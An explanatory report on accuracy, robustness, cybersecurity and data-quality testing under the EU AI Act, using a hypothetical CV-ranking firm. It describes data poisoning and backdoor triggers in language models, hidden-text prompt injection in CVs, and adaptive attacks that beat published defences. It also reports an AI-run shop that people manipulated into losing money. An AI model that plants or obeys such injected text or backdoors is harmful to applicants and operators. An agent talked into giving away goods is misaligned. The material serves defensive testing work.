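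These margins cover only the chance involved in which applicants were sampled for the test. They don't account for wrong labels, or for an employer whose applicants differ from those in the test. The firm should also decide before testing whether the measured accuracy or the lower end of the range has to meet the requirement. If a customer demands 91% accuracy, version A passes on its measured 92% but fails on the lower end of its range.

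### Accuracy for one person

Annex IV requires degrees of accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons". Most readers take this to mean results by group. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) suggest that it could also cover results for individuals. They are concerned that equally accurate models can make their mistakes on different people. For example, an applicant may lose an interview because the firm happened to choose one model over another that was equally accurate.

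They propose that a provider train many models of similar accuracy and count how often the models disagree about each person. If 120 of 200 models would reject an applicant and 80 would shortlist her, her conflict ratio is 80/200, or 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5. In an experiment, they trained simple decision trees on artificial data in which half the cases were predictable and half were impossible to predict. Ten thousand trees trained on identical data badly underestimated the conflict, while 200 trees trained on different random samples of the data came close to the right answer.

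The ratio would help identify doubtful CVs for a recruiter to review, although few firms could afford to retrain a large language model 200 times. It is less convincing as a measure of accuracy. If all the models have learned the same prejudice from past recruiters, they will all reject the same suitable woman, and her conflict ratio will be zero. The experiments also treated models as comparable if they were up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, so some of the disagreement may come from worse models. A firm should use a much narrower limit.

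### Testing for accidents

Robustness tests repeat the measurement under worse conditions. The first four columns of a test plan for the CV ranker might look like this. The pass marks are invented because no standard sets them.

| Test | What the firm varies | What it measures | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy inputs | Scan quality, typos, layout, wording | Recall, and how many shortlist decisions change | Recall falls by at most 3 points |
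| Missing inputs | Dates, job titles or whole pages deleted | Changes in score, and warnings to the recruiter | A warning for at least 99% of CVs with a missing page |
| Distribution shift | Employers, occupations, countries or years absent from training | Recall and precision in each new setting | Lower end of the range stays above the declared level |
| Injected faults | Text extractor switched off, database delayed, files corrupted | Wrong scores issued, time to alarm and recovery | No score based on an empty or outdated file |
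| Fallback and redundancy | Main component disabled during normal use | Whether a backup or a recruiter takes over, and how fast | Every application handled within the promised time |

To test the effect of noisy inputs, the firm should use clean and noisy versions of the same applications. Suppose version A gets 92% of 1,000 clean CVs right, but only 88% when the same CVs are poorly scanned. If 60 correct decisions became wrong and 20 wrong ones became correct, the drop is four percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. With two separate sets of CVs, the margin would be 2.6 points. Pairing also shows that scan quality changed the result for 80 people, twice as many as the drop in accuracy suggests.

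Fault tests often find no failures, which is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem. If the firm corrupts 300 files and the ranker handles every one properly, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. If the firm uses two text extractors for redundancy but both rely on the same software library, they will probably fail on the same CVs, so the firm should test them with files known to break that library.

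### How far performance falls in new settings

The best-known medical example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), in which Zech and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 (range 0.745 to 0.885) on images from Indiana University's hospitals.

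Zech and colleagues also explained why the first result was so good. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and a network could tell almost perfectly where an image came from. Ranking the patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The test data were properly separate from the training data, but both contained the same shortcut. A CV ranker could learn a similar shortcut if one customer hired a much larger share of its applicants than the others did and used its own application form.

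*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of tests for distribution shift, reports a larger drop in accuracy. In one test, networks learned to recognise cancer in tissue images from three hospitals. Their accuracy was 93.2% on other images from those hospitals but 70.3% on images from a hospital they had never seen. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

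Both studies are old, and later methods score well above 90% on the unseen hospital in *WILDS*, so large drops can be avoided, at least on a public test that researchers have had years to work on. The studies are still good evidence that a provider can't predict performance at a new customer by testing on a random split of its old data.

The provider's instructions to a language model can also affect its test results. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of questions, such as spacing and punctuation. The accuracy of one model, Llama 2 13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions and found much less variation with better scoring. Older scoring methods had often marked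 correct answers as wrong because they were worded differently. The firm should still test several wordings of its instructions, but it should check for scoring errors before attributing any variation to the model.

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. He got 80 different answers, even though he used the setting that always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

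The answers differed because servers process requests in batches, and batch size slightly changes the rounding. With modified software, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. Such differences are harmless in a biography, but in a ranker, a change in server load could push an applicant below the cut-off. The CV firm can test for this by scoring each application ten times at different loads and counting how many applicants move on or off the shortlist.

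### Turning the articles into tests

There are three proposals for connecting these techniques to the wording of the Act. In the framework by Tamponi and colleagues, a provider considers the use case, the data and the type of model to work out which disturbances matter, then chooses tests, metrics and limits to match. They compare two studies of disease detection from images. One tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack, while the other trained a tuberculosis classifier on X-rays from Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both measured AUROC before and after the change, but neither test would have been much use for the other classifier.

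Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to set out common principles and sector standards to list the likely disturbances. They also propose a public repository of current methods, to which providers could add new methods and their experience of using them. This would suit a field in which benchmarks can become outdated within months, but companies have little reason to tell competitors and regulators which tests their products failed. Tamponi and colleagues say that a similar catalogue run by the OECD is already out of date.

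The mapping by Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, is closer to an auditor's checklist. It divides the Act into 11 high-level requirements and assigns verification methods to each. A method is either a control, which checks procedures and safeguards, or a test, which measures behaviour. It applies to the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. The seven methods for technical robustness and safety are:

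- stress testing with extreme loads and unusual cases;
- drift detection, which monitors changes in the incoming data;
- chaos engineering, or deliberately causing faults in realistic conditions;
- backup components that take over after a failure;
- red teaming, in which testers attack the system;
- handover to a human;
- calibration of the system's confidence scores.

Buscemi and colleagues applied the mapping to a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is testing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. The mapping helps an auditor see which evidence is missing, but it sets no pass marks. It classes backup components and human handover as controls, so an auditor could mark both as present without switching off a component to test them. The only method it lists under accuracy and uncertainty is calibration, although performance metrics appear later under documentation. Calibration alone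 proves little about accuracy, since a ranker that gives everyone the same score can be perfectly calibrated.

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to an actual test. It links a free set of benchmarks for language models to the Act's principles. Some of its robustness tests reword general knowledge questions, or add spelling mistakes or dialect, and check whether the model still answers correctly. Others make a small change that should alter the answer, such as turning a positive film review into a negative one, or look for contradictions between a model's answers.

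The first version scored 12 models between 0 and 1. For technical robustness and safety, the scores ranged from 0.40 for Mistral 7B to 0.83 for GPT-4 Turbo. These models are now obsolete, but the scoring has lasting problems. The robustness and safety score is a plain average that includes resistance to attack, so a model that handles typos poorly could make up for it by resisting attacks well. On privacy, Guldimann and colleagues gave every model full marks because the benchmark could not detect any memorised personal data. That result may reflect the benchmark's limits more than the models' privacy.

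ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI* page lists 27 benchmarks in the current version, five of them for robustness. This version uses harder questions and often judges a model's full written answer instead of the probabilities it assigns to each option. That change is sensible given Hua and colleagues' findings, but it means the old and new scores aren't comparable.

Tech Monitor reported that a European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, welcomed COMPL-AI when it appeared. But it has no official status, and its developers say its results have no legal force. After testing smaller versions of the Chinese DeepSeek models with COMPL-AI, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT announced "significant compliance gaps". That wording overstates what the tests show about compliance with the high-risk rules, which apply to complete systems rather than to models alone. The CV firm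 could use COMPL-AI to choose between language models, but not to measure how well its product ranks nurses.

### Benchmarks under Article 15(2)

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with metrology bodies, which are responsible for reliable measurement, but sets no deadline. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page refers to EU laws on weighing and measuring instruments as a point of comparison. Those laws can limit the error of a shop scale because a kilogram is the same everywhere, but there is no common standard for measuring whether someone is a suitable nurse.

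In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues were unsure whether anyone was developing benchmarks under Article 15(2). By early December, the Commission appears to have published none for high-risk systems. Some metrology institutes work on AI independently of that provision. France's LNE, for example, has certified companies' AI development processes since 2021, but not the accuracy of their products.

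The Commission's research centre has published outside experts' work on benchmarks for a different part of the Act. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine scores from several benchmarks and compare the total with that of a reference model, such as GPT-4o. The result would help decide which general-purpose models are capable enough to face extra duties. Providers might therefore do badly on purpose to avoid those duties, whereas a provider of a high-risk system wants to score well. Their suggestions to update the benchmarks and thresholds every six months, and to keep some test questions private so that developers can't train on them, would also suit Article 15.

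### Fixed or context-dependent pass marks

A fixed pass mark would make the law much easier to enforce. An authority can quickly check whether the CV firm documented its accuracy, but must use judgement to decide whether that accuracy suits the intended purpose. A checklist by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS separates the two kinds of evidence for this reason. With a fixed mark, employers could also compare competing products, and small firms would know what to aim for. Providers could not guarantee themselves a pass by setting their own mark after seeing the results.

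Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform thresholds cannot work across the Act. Even within one hospital, software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should do better than the dermatologist, while lower accuracy may be enough for software that only helps family doctors decide whom to refer. The same threshold can also be easy or hard to meet. For software that screens applicants, 90% accuracy is trivial if 5% of applicants are suitable, because rejecting everyone scores 95%, but quite strict if half are.

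They are right to reject a single pass mark for all high-risk systems, or even for all CV rankers. Their argument is weaker against pass marks for narrow tasks with an agreed test set, such as detecting one disease on one type of scan. It is also compatible with fixed rules on procedure. Standards could require every provider to set its pass mark before the final test, show that its system beats both a trivial rule and the method it replaces, count the margin of error against the system, and publish results by group.

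The CV firm would naturally compare its ranker with the recruiters who now read the applications. It would have to decide whether to match the average recruiter or the best one, and would need a measure of suitability that doesn't come from those recruiters. Suppose the recruiters find 78% of the suitable applicants and version A finds 80%, with a margin of 5.5 points. The firm can't claim that its ranker is better, because the lower end of version A's range is 74.5%. If the firm had promised in advance to be no more than five points worse than the recruiters, version A would pass, although a careful auditor would also ask for the margin on the recruiters' 78%.

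## Tests against deliberate attacks

When random faults cause no failures in a test, the CV firm can estimate how rare such failures are. It can't do the same for attacks, because an attacker looks for the one kind of file that works and then uses only that kind.

### The five items in Article 15(5)

Someone with access to the firm's old hiring records could tamper with them to make the ranker favour people who took a particular course, an attack called data poisoning. A more careful attacker might plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour only when a certain word or mark, called the trigger, appears in the input. The ranker would then pass its ordinary tests, because none of the test CVs contains the trigger.

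Model poisoning can do the same damage through a ready-made component, such as a language model the firm downloads. The model consists of billions of numbers, and the firm can't find a backdoor by reading them.

The typical adversarial example in hiring is a CV with invisible text. If the attack works, an unsuitable applicant gets an interview that would have gone to someone else.

A confidentiality attack might reveal that someone's CV was in the training data, which would imply she had been looking for a new job. Another might let a competitor copy the ranker by collecting enough of its scores.

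The Act does not define "model flaws", but the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, defines them as weaknesses in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that someone exploits. For example, if the ranker's score kept rising with the number of skills listed, applicants could exploit that by listing hundreds.

The Act uses five verbs for dealing with these problems: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Responding means limiting the damage immediately, and resolving means removing the cause. In the draft, controlling means limiting or containing the consequences over time, so it matters most when the other measures have failed. The table gives an example of each for the CV firm.

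| | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Restrict who can edit hiring records | Compare records with protected copies | Stop training on suspect records | Delete them and retrain | Limit how many records one customer can supply |
| Model poisoning | Use only suppliers that sign their files | Run each new model on the same test CVs | Return to the previous model | Replace the component | Give the model no access to other systems |
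| Adversarial examples | Discard text that people can't see | Compare the visible page with the extracted text | Send the CV to a recruiter | Correct the filter and rescore the vacancy | Have a recruiter read every shortlisted CV |
| Confidentiality attacks | Remove names and addresses before training | Look for unusual series of queries | Suspend the account | Retrain without the exposed data | Limit queries and the detail of answers |
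| Model flaws | Review the design before training | Test extreme but possible CVs | Switch off the affected function | Correct the model and retest it | Cap how much one item can add to a score |

### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN sent prEN 18282 to its members for enquiry on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. The draft covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves ordinary IT security to other standards. It includes both organisational and technical measures.

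The draft takes a provider through a chain of steps. For the CV firm, they might look like this:

1. Circumstances: anyone can send in a CV, and recruiters read only the top 20.
2. Vulnerabilities: the text extractor passes invisible text to the model.
3. Threats: applicants hide keywords to raise their scores.
4. Risks: the firm estimates how often this will happen and how much harm it will do.
5. Measures: a filter removes text that people can't see.
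6. Tests: the firm tries the filter on hidden text that its developers did not use to build it.

The firm must document each step. An auditor can therefore follow the steps in either direction, and will notice if a threat has no test or if a filter addresses no identified threat.

The testing clause has separate parts for resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and exploitation of the model. It also covers red-team tests, what testers should assume an attacker knows, and the events in a system's life that call for testing. Another part sets acceptance criteria, but it shares a single page with four other headings, so it can't contain detailed pass marks for every kind of attack. According to the draft, there will be "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal, but the provider will probably still have to choose most of the numbers.

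Two of the draft's principles limit what a provider has to achieve. Principle 4 states that eliminating all cybersecurity risks is impossible and that the draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks. Under Principle 3, a provider that can't reasonably use a particular technique may use another measure if it can justify the choice in the technical documentation.

The second allowance is sensible for a firm that builds on another company's language model, because the firm can't check the model's training data for poisoning but can test how the model behaves. The weakness is that, under internal control, the firm that writes the justification also decides whether to accept it. A careful auditor would ask for evidence that the alternative had been tested against the same attacks as the measure it replaced.

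### How few poisoned documents suffice

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make it write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

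The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. There, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success.

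Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, or for behaviours more harmful than writing gibberish, which is a simple one. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows, and in one of their experiments further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. Anthropic also says that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model.

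The figure of 250 therefore doesn't apply to a CV ranker, but the reasoning about percentages does. If outsiders can alter 1% of the firm's 35,000 training records, they can alter 350 records. The firm should report that number, because 1% sounds harmless.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even make an attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues instructed a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none that didn't.

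Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine two features, the name and the number task. Training on these examples alone can't separate the two, and tends to link the German to the task. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the share of the unwanted behaviour that the model shows when the trigger appears:

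L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. The formula doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data.

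The effect also appeared with more harmful behaviour, though smaller. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of cheating at tasks, under a prompt that asked for cheating. With that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise badly misaligned after training, compared with 4.3% before. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7%.

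These experiments show that checking datasets separately can miss a backdoor, but not how common the problem is, because they used two small language models, a simple image classifier and data the researchers had built for the purpose. If the CV firm screens each customer's hiring records separately, it may find every batch harmless and then create a backdoor by merging them. The trigger could be as ordinary as one customer's application form. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such marks of origin before combining data from different sources, but they have not tested this. Either way, the firm should test the model trained on the combined data.

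### Hidden text in real CVs

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ, where one of them works, and found that about 1% contained hidden text meant to influence automated screening. They built two detectors to find it. One looks for text with suspicious visual properties and uses a language model to judge whether it is accidental. The other compares an image of the page with the text that software extracts from it.

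The true share may be higher, because the hand checks mainly showed that the detectors raise few false alarms. The study counted attempts and did not measure how many succeeded. Even 1% can matter a great deal in a ranking. If 1,000 people apply for 20 interview places, about ten CVs will contain hidden text. If eight of those reach the top 20, they take 40% of the interviews.

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, measured how often such attacks work. They matched 1,000 real professional profiles with 1,000 job advertisements and had language models sort the applicants into three levels, from no match to strong match. They tried four kinds of manipulation in four places in the profile and counted an attack as successful if the applicant rose by at least one level. Some kinds succeeded more than 80% of the time.

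The defences tested were weak, and they caused more honest applicants to be rejected. Warning the model in its instructions reduced attacks by 10.1% and raised false rejections by 12.5%. Special training to recognise foreign instructions did slightly better, reducing attacks by 15.4% and raising false rejections by 10.4%. The two together reduced attacks by 26.3%. A provider that reports only the drop in attacks would hide a loss of accuracy that Article 15 also requires it to consider.

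*ResumeShield* (2026) instead keeps an applicant's text out of the channel through which the model receives its instructions. This addresses the cause of the problem rather than each new hiding place. But Zhang and colleagues found that more than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instructions. These were mostly lists of skills or invented experience, which a model could still count in the applicant's favour even if it read them only as data. The CV firm therefore also needs to remove invisible text. Neither measure prevents an applicant from lying in visible text, which a recruiter has to catch in the usual way.

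### Altered images

Image classifiers have the longest record of attack testing. RobustBench is a public ranking of models trained to withstand altered images, and its standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attack programs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 ranked models. The best one on ImageNet correctly classified 78.8% of the unaltered photographs. Its accuracy fell to 62.1% when the attack could change every colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255, which people would hardly notice.

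The 62.1% figure is an upper limit, because a better attack might find more errors, whereas certified accuracy is a lower limit. The protection also reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs, where the 30 ImageNet models scored on average 8.5 percentage points lower than ordinary models with the same architecture. Developers of robust models seldom publish this comparison, so an auditor should ask for it.

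Robust models don't necessarily judge images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two of four robust classifiers gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because one classifier in each pair always matched the person's choice. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust models that were not involved in making the images. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

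A provider can therefore use a good AutoAttack score to show that a system resists tiny changes in an image, but not that it is reliable in general. Whether 62.1% would be enough depends on who has access to the input. Someone standing at an industrial press can't alter the individual pixels that its safety camera records, but they can wear unusual gloves, which AutoAttack doesn't test for.

### What a trained system gives away

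The usual test for leaks is membership inference, in which the tester tries to tell whether particular data were used in training. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) applied this test to tokenizers, the components that split text into the pieces a language model processes. The results are AUROC scores, where guessing would score 0.5.

One defence removed selected tokens from the tokenizer's vocabulary. An attacker who knew about it and changed method scored as high as 0.694. Protection looked near-perfect when the attacker didn't know about the defence, with a score of only 0.548. A different defence, which removed rare tokens, lowered the adapted attacker's score to about 0.591, but only after deleting roughly 115,000 tokens. None of the defences lowered a well-informed attacker's score to the level of guessing.

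These scores are averages, which can hide the people most at risk. An attacker who is unsure about most of the CV firm's former applicants might still be nearly certain about one with a very unusual career. The firm should report both the average and the number of people its testers could identify with high confidence.

### Attackers who adapt

Defences for language models also often fail against attacks adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against hidden instructions and against users who try to make a model break its own rules. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks got through, but they had usually tested with a fixed list of known attacks, or with general attack programs that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues adjusted their attacks to each defence, used plenty of computing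 power, and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Participants in a competition they held, which had over 500 entrants, also found ways past the defences.

Newer defences may be somewhat better, but adapted attacks still get past them more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that stopped nearly all attacks in a fixed test let through up to half of the adapted attacks. That figure comes from 40 cases chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable to them, so it isn't an estimate of how often attacks would succeed in everyday use.

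If a test uses a fixed list of attacks, developers can prepare for exactly those attacks. For this reason, RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks alongside AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist that is still useful to an auditor. Under the checklist, testers must adapt their attacks to the defence, try several different kinds, and check that each attack has run long enough to reach its full strength.

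The attackers in these studies could try repeatedly and see the results, whereas a job applicant normally sends one CV and never learns its score. A success rate of 90% therefore overstates what a typical applicant could achieve. But a company that sells CV templates could open a trial account with the CV firm, experiment until something works and sell the result to thousands of people. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. The firm should test against this stronger attacker, and it can make the attack harder by limiting what trial accounts can do.

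### One assessment before sale

The CV firm might test its ranker in November 2027, find that the filter stops every known form of hidden text, and sign its declaration of conformity. In March 2028 a new method of hiding text spreads on social media. The ranker hasn't changed, so there has been no substantial modification and the Act doesn't require a new conformity assessment. The test report still describes the November results accurately, but it is no longer good evidence that the ranker is secure.

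Article 15(1) requires consistent cybersecurity throughout the system's lifecycle, so the firm should date its results, name the version it tested and decide in advance what will lead to a new test. Sensible triggers include a new language model, a new file format, a newly published attack and an attempted attack that the firm detects in use. The draft standard supports this approach by providing for testing at certain points in a system's life, but a firm could meet that provision with a fixed list of attacks that it never updates. Each new round should include attacks that the defence's developers haven't seen.

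The problem is greater for AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly relies on a system's risks staying fairly stable after deployment, and that occasional oversight is not enough for systems that act on their own. They describe Anthropic's experiment with an AI-run office shop, which used better models and tools in its second round. In Anthropic's own offices, the shop did much better than in the first round. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, with different users, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. People found the shop easy to manipulate in both rounds.

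### What counts as appropriate protection

A high-risk system built on a language model can arguably be "resilient", and carry the CE mark, even if no known method fully secures the model against hidden instructions. One could argue otherwise, but the usual reply is that the Act requires only solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues support this reading. They think the wording allows for complex models being unable to resist every attack, because nobody can foresee all attacks and attackers keep adapting.

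The Act doesn't require high-risk AI to be completely secure, which even ordinary software never is. Since nobody could meet such a duty, it would amount to a ban that the legislators did not write. But Article 9 still requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and an unavoidable risk may be too high to accept. Providers' defences are also judged against the state of the art. A provider isn't at fault for lacking a defence that nobody has invented, but it would struggle to excuse the absence of a cheap and well-known one, such as a filter for invisible text.

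Some attacks will succeed, so whether a defence is good enough depends largely on what a successful attack can do. In the CV ranker, hidden text can push an unsuitable applicant onto the shortlist. If the screen shows recruiters the hidden text and they read every shortlisted CV, they will catch many of these cases, and the remaining risk may well be acceptable. The possible harm is greater with an agent that can also open other applicants' files and send emails, because one hidden instruction could make it disclose hundreds of people's personal data. A defence that fails even a few times in a hundred would be too weak for that agent, and the provider should remove its access to the files or to email.

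## Examination of training data

A test can show that the CV ranker misses suitable nurses, but it seldom shows why. The cause is often in the old applications the firm used for training, which may include too few nurses or record careless judgements about them. Article 10(3) gives no formula for relevance, representativeness, freedom from errors or completeness, so the firm has to take its measures from statistics and technical standards.

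### Measuring relevance, errors and gaps

The firm can measure relevance first by record and then by field. Suppose its archive holds 52,000 applications, 2,000 of them for warehouse jobs that the ranker doesn't cover. Then 96% of the records are relevant, and the firm can leave out the rest. It can run an ablation test on each field, such as job title or postcode, by removing the field, retraining the model and checking whether recall falls. The firm can drop any field that makes no difference. But a field that helps isn't automatically relevant, because a postcode, for example, may only predict which districts past recruiters disliked. So the firm also needs someone who knows the job to explain why the field should matter.

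Errors can occur in the facts or in the labels, which here are the recruiters' past judgements of who was suitable. To estimate the rate of factual errors, the firm can draw 400 records at random and compare them with the original CVs. If 12 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 5.2%.

Labels are harder to check because there is no original to compare them with. The usual method is to have a second recruiter judge the same CVs without seeing the first verdict. Some agreement would arise by chance, and a measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

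κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two recruiters each call 20% of the CVs suitable and agree on 84% of them. By chance they would agree on 68% (20% × 20% plus 80% × 80%), so kappa is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A high kappa makes careless labelling unlikely, but it does not rule out a prejudice that both recruiters share.

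Wrong labels distort testing as well as training. If a random 5% of the test labels are wrong, a ranker that classifies 95% of applicants correctly will have a measured accuracy of 90.5%.

The simplest measure of completeness is the share of required fields that contain a value. According to *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026), the Act's idea of completeness is broader and includes whether the data cover the relevant populations. Both matter in practice. Suppose 10,000 of the firm's 50,000 applicants have had a career break, and employment dates are missing from 15% of their records but only 2% of the others. Overall, 95.4% of the records have dates, but if the firm deletes the other 2,300, almost two-thirds of the people it removes will have had career breaks.

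Open-source tools such as Great Expectations and Evidently AI, both cited in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026), can repeat checks for missing values whenever new data arrive, but they can't determine whether a recruiter's decision was correct.

### Comparing the dataset with the applicants

To measure representativeness, the firm has to estimate who will apply. It can use its customers' records and, for new customers, labour market statistics. The table uses invented figures for a firm that first sold to software companies and now also sells to hospitals.

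| Occupation | Applications in the dataset | Share of the dataset | Share of expected applicants | Ratio of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 35,000 | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |
| Office work | 12,500 | 25% | 30% | 0.8 |
| Nursing | 2,500 | 5% | 40% | 0.1 |

The total mismatch is half the sum of the differences between the two shares, or (40 + 5 + 35)/2 = 40 percentage points, so the firm would have to replace 40% of its records to match the expected applicants.

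It could instead give each nursing application in the test set eight times its normal weight and count the software applications less. Weighting corrects the average but makes the result less certain. A common formula for the effective sample size is:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With these weights, the firm's 10,000 test applications give only about as much statistical precision as 2,700 unweighted ones. If all the nurses in the dataset applied to the same private clinic in Dublin, weighting would count each of their applications eight times, and the firm would still know nothing about nurses in Warsaw.

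Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently" representative, and a learning curve can help the firm decide how much training data is sufficient. The firm trains the ranker with 500, 1,000 and then 2,000 nursing applications and measures its recall for nurses each time. If recall rises from 60% to 70% to 76%, the firm should collect more applications. If recall rises from 78% to 80% and stays there, more applications of the same kind will hardly help.

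The firm should repeat the comparison for sex, age, country and disability as far as it can, but it usually has no figures for ethnic origin.

### Standards and dataset documentation

A European standard for examining training data, prEN 18284, is being drafted. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes the draft as defining metrics and methods for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. The draft covers training, validation and test data for any kind of AI. Work began in September 2024, according to CEN.

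Davenport (2025), the mathematician who convenes the responsible working group, outlined a June 2025 version of the standard in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. It had separate chapters for raw data and for annotations, such as recruiters' verdicts, which is sensible because the two go wrong in different ways. Other chapters covered releasing, maintaining and retiring a dataset, and the "semantic independence" of test data, which presumably means that a test CV should not just reword a training CV.

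A firm that applies this standard will also have to apply the draft bias standard, prEN 18283, because it is a binding reference in this one, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The bias standard covers unintended bias from data and model design, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The working group revised both drafts at a workshop in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to send them to the European Commission by 15 June, but Portail Qualité still listed them as under development in July. Davenport's outline included a request for outside help with the measures of bias, so the firm shouldn't count on the final text to set numerical limits.

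Meanwhile, the firm can use the international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning. Part 2, from 2024, is the most useful because it contains the measures. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but defines no detailed methods or metrics, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*. Part 4 describes a process for preparing data, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* mentions labelling training data. CEN and CENELEC have considered adopting the series in Europe, and the public enquiry on CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1*, which covers terminology, ended in April 2025. Applying these standards creates no presumption of conformity with Article 10. A separate technical report, CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), covers their relationship to EU law.

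An auditor can make little use of measures without being able to find out where the data came from. In one scenario in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of practitioners, a team has to show auditors that its training data meet quality and compliance requirements. The best-known remedy is a standard questionnaire that accompanies each dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposes questions about why the dataset was created, what it contains, how the data were collected, cleaned and labelled, what the dataset is suitable for and who maintains it. These questions correspond closely to the items in Article 10(2).

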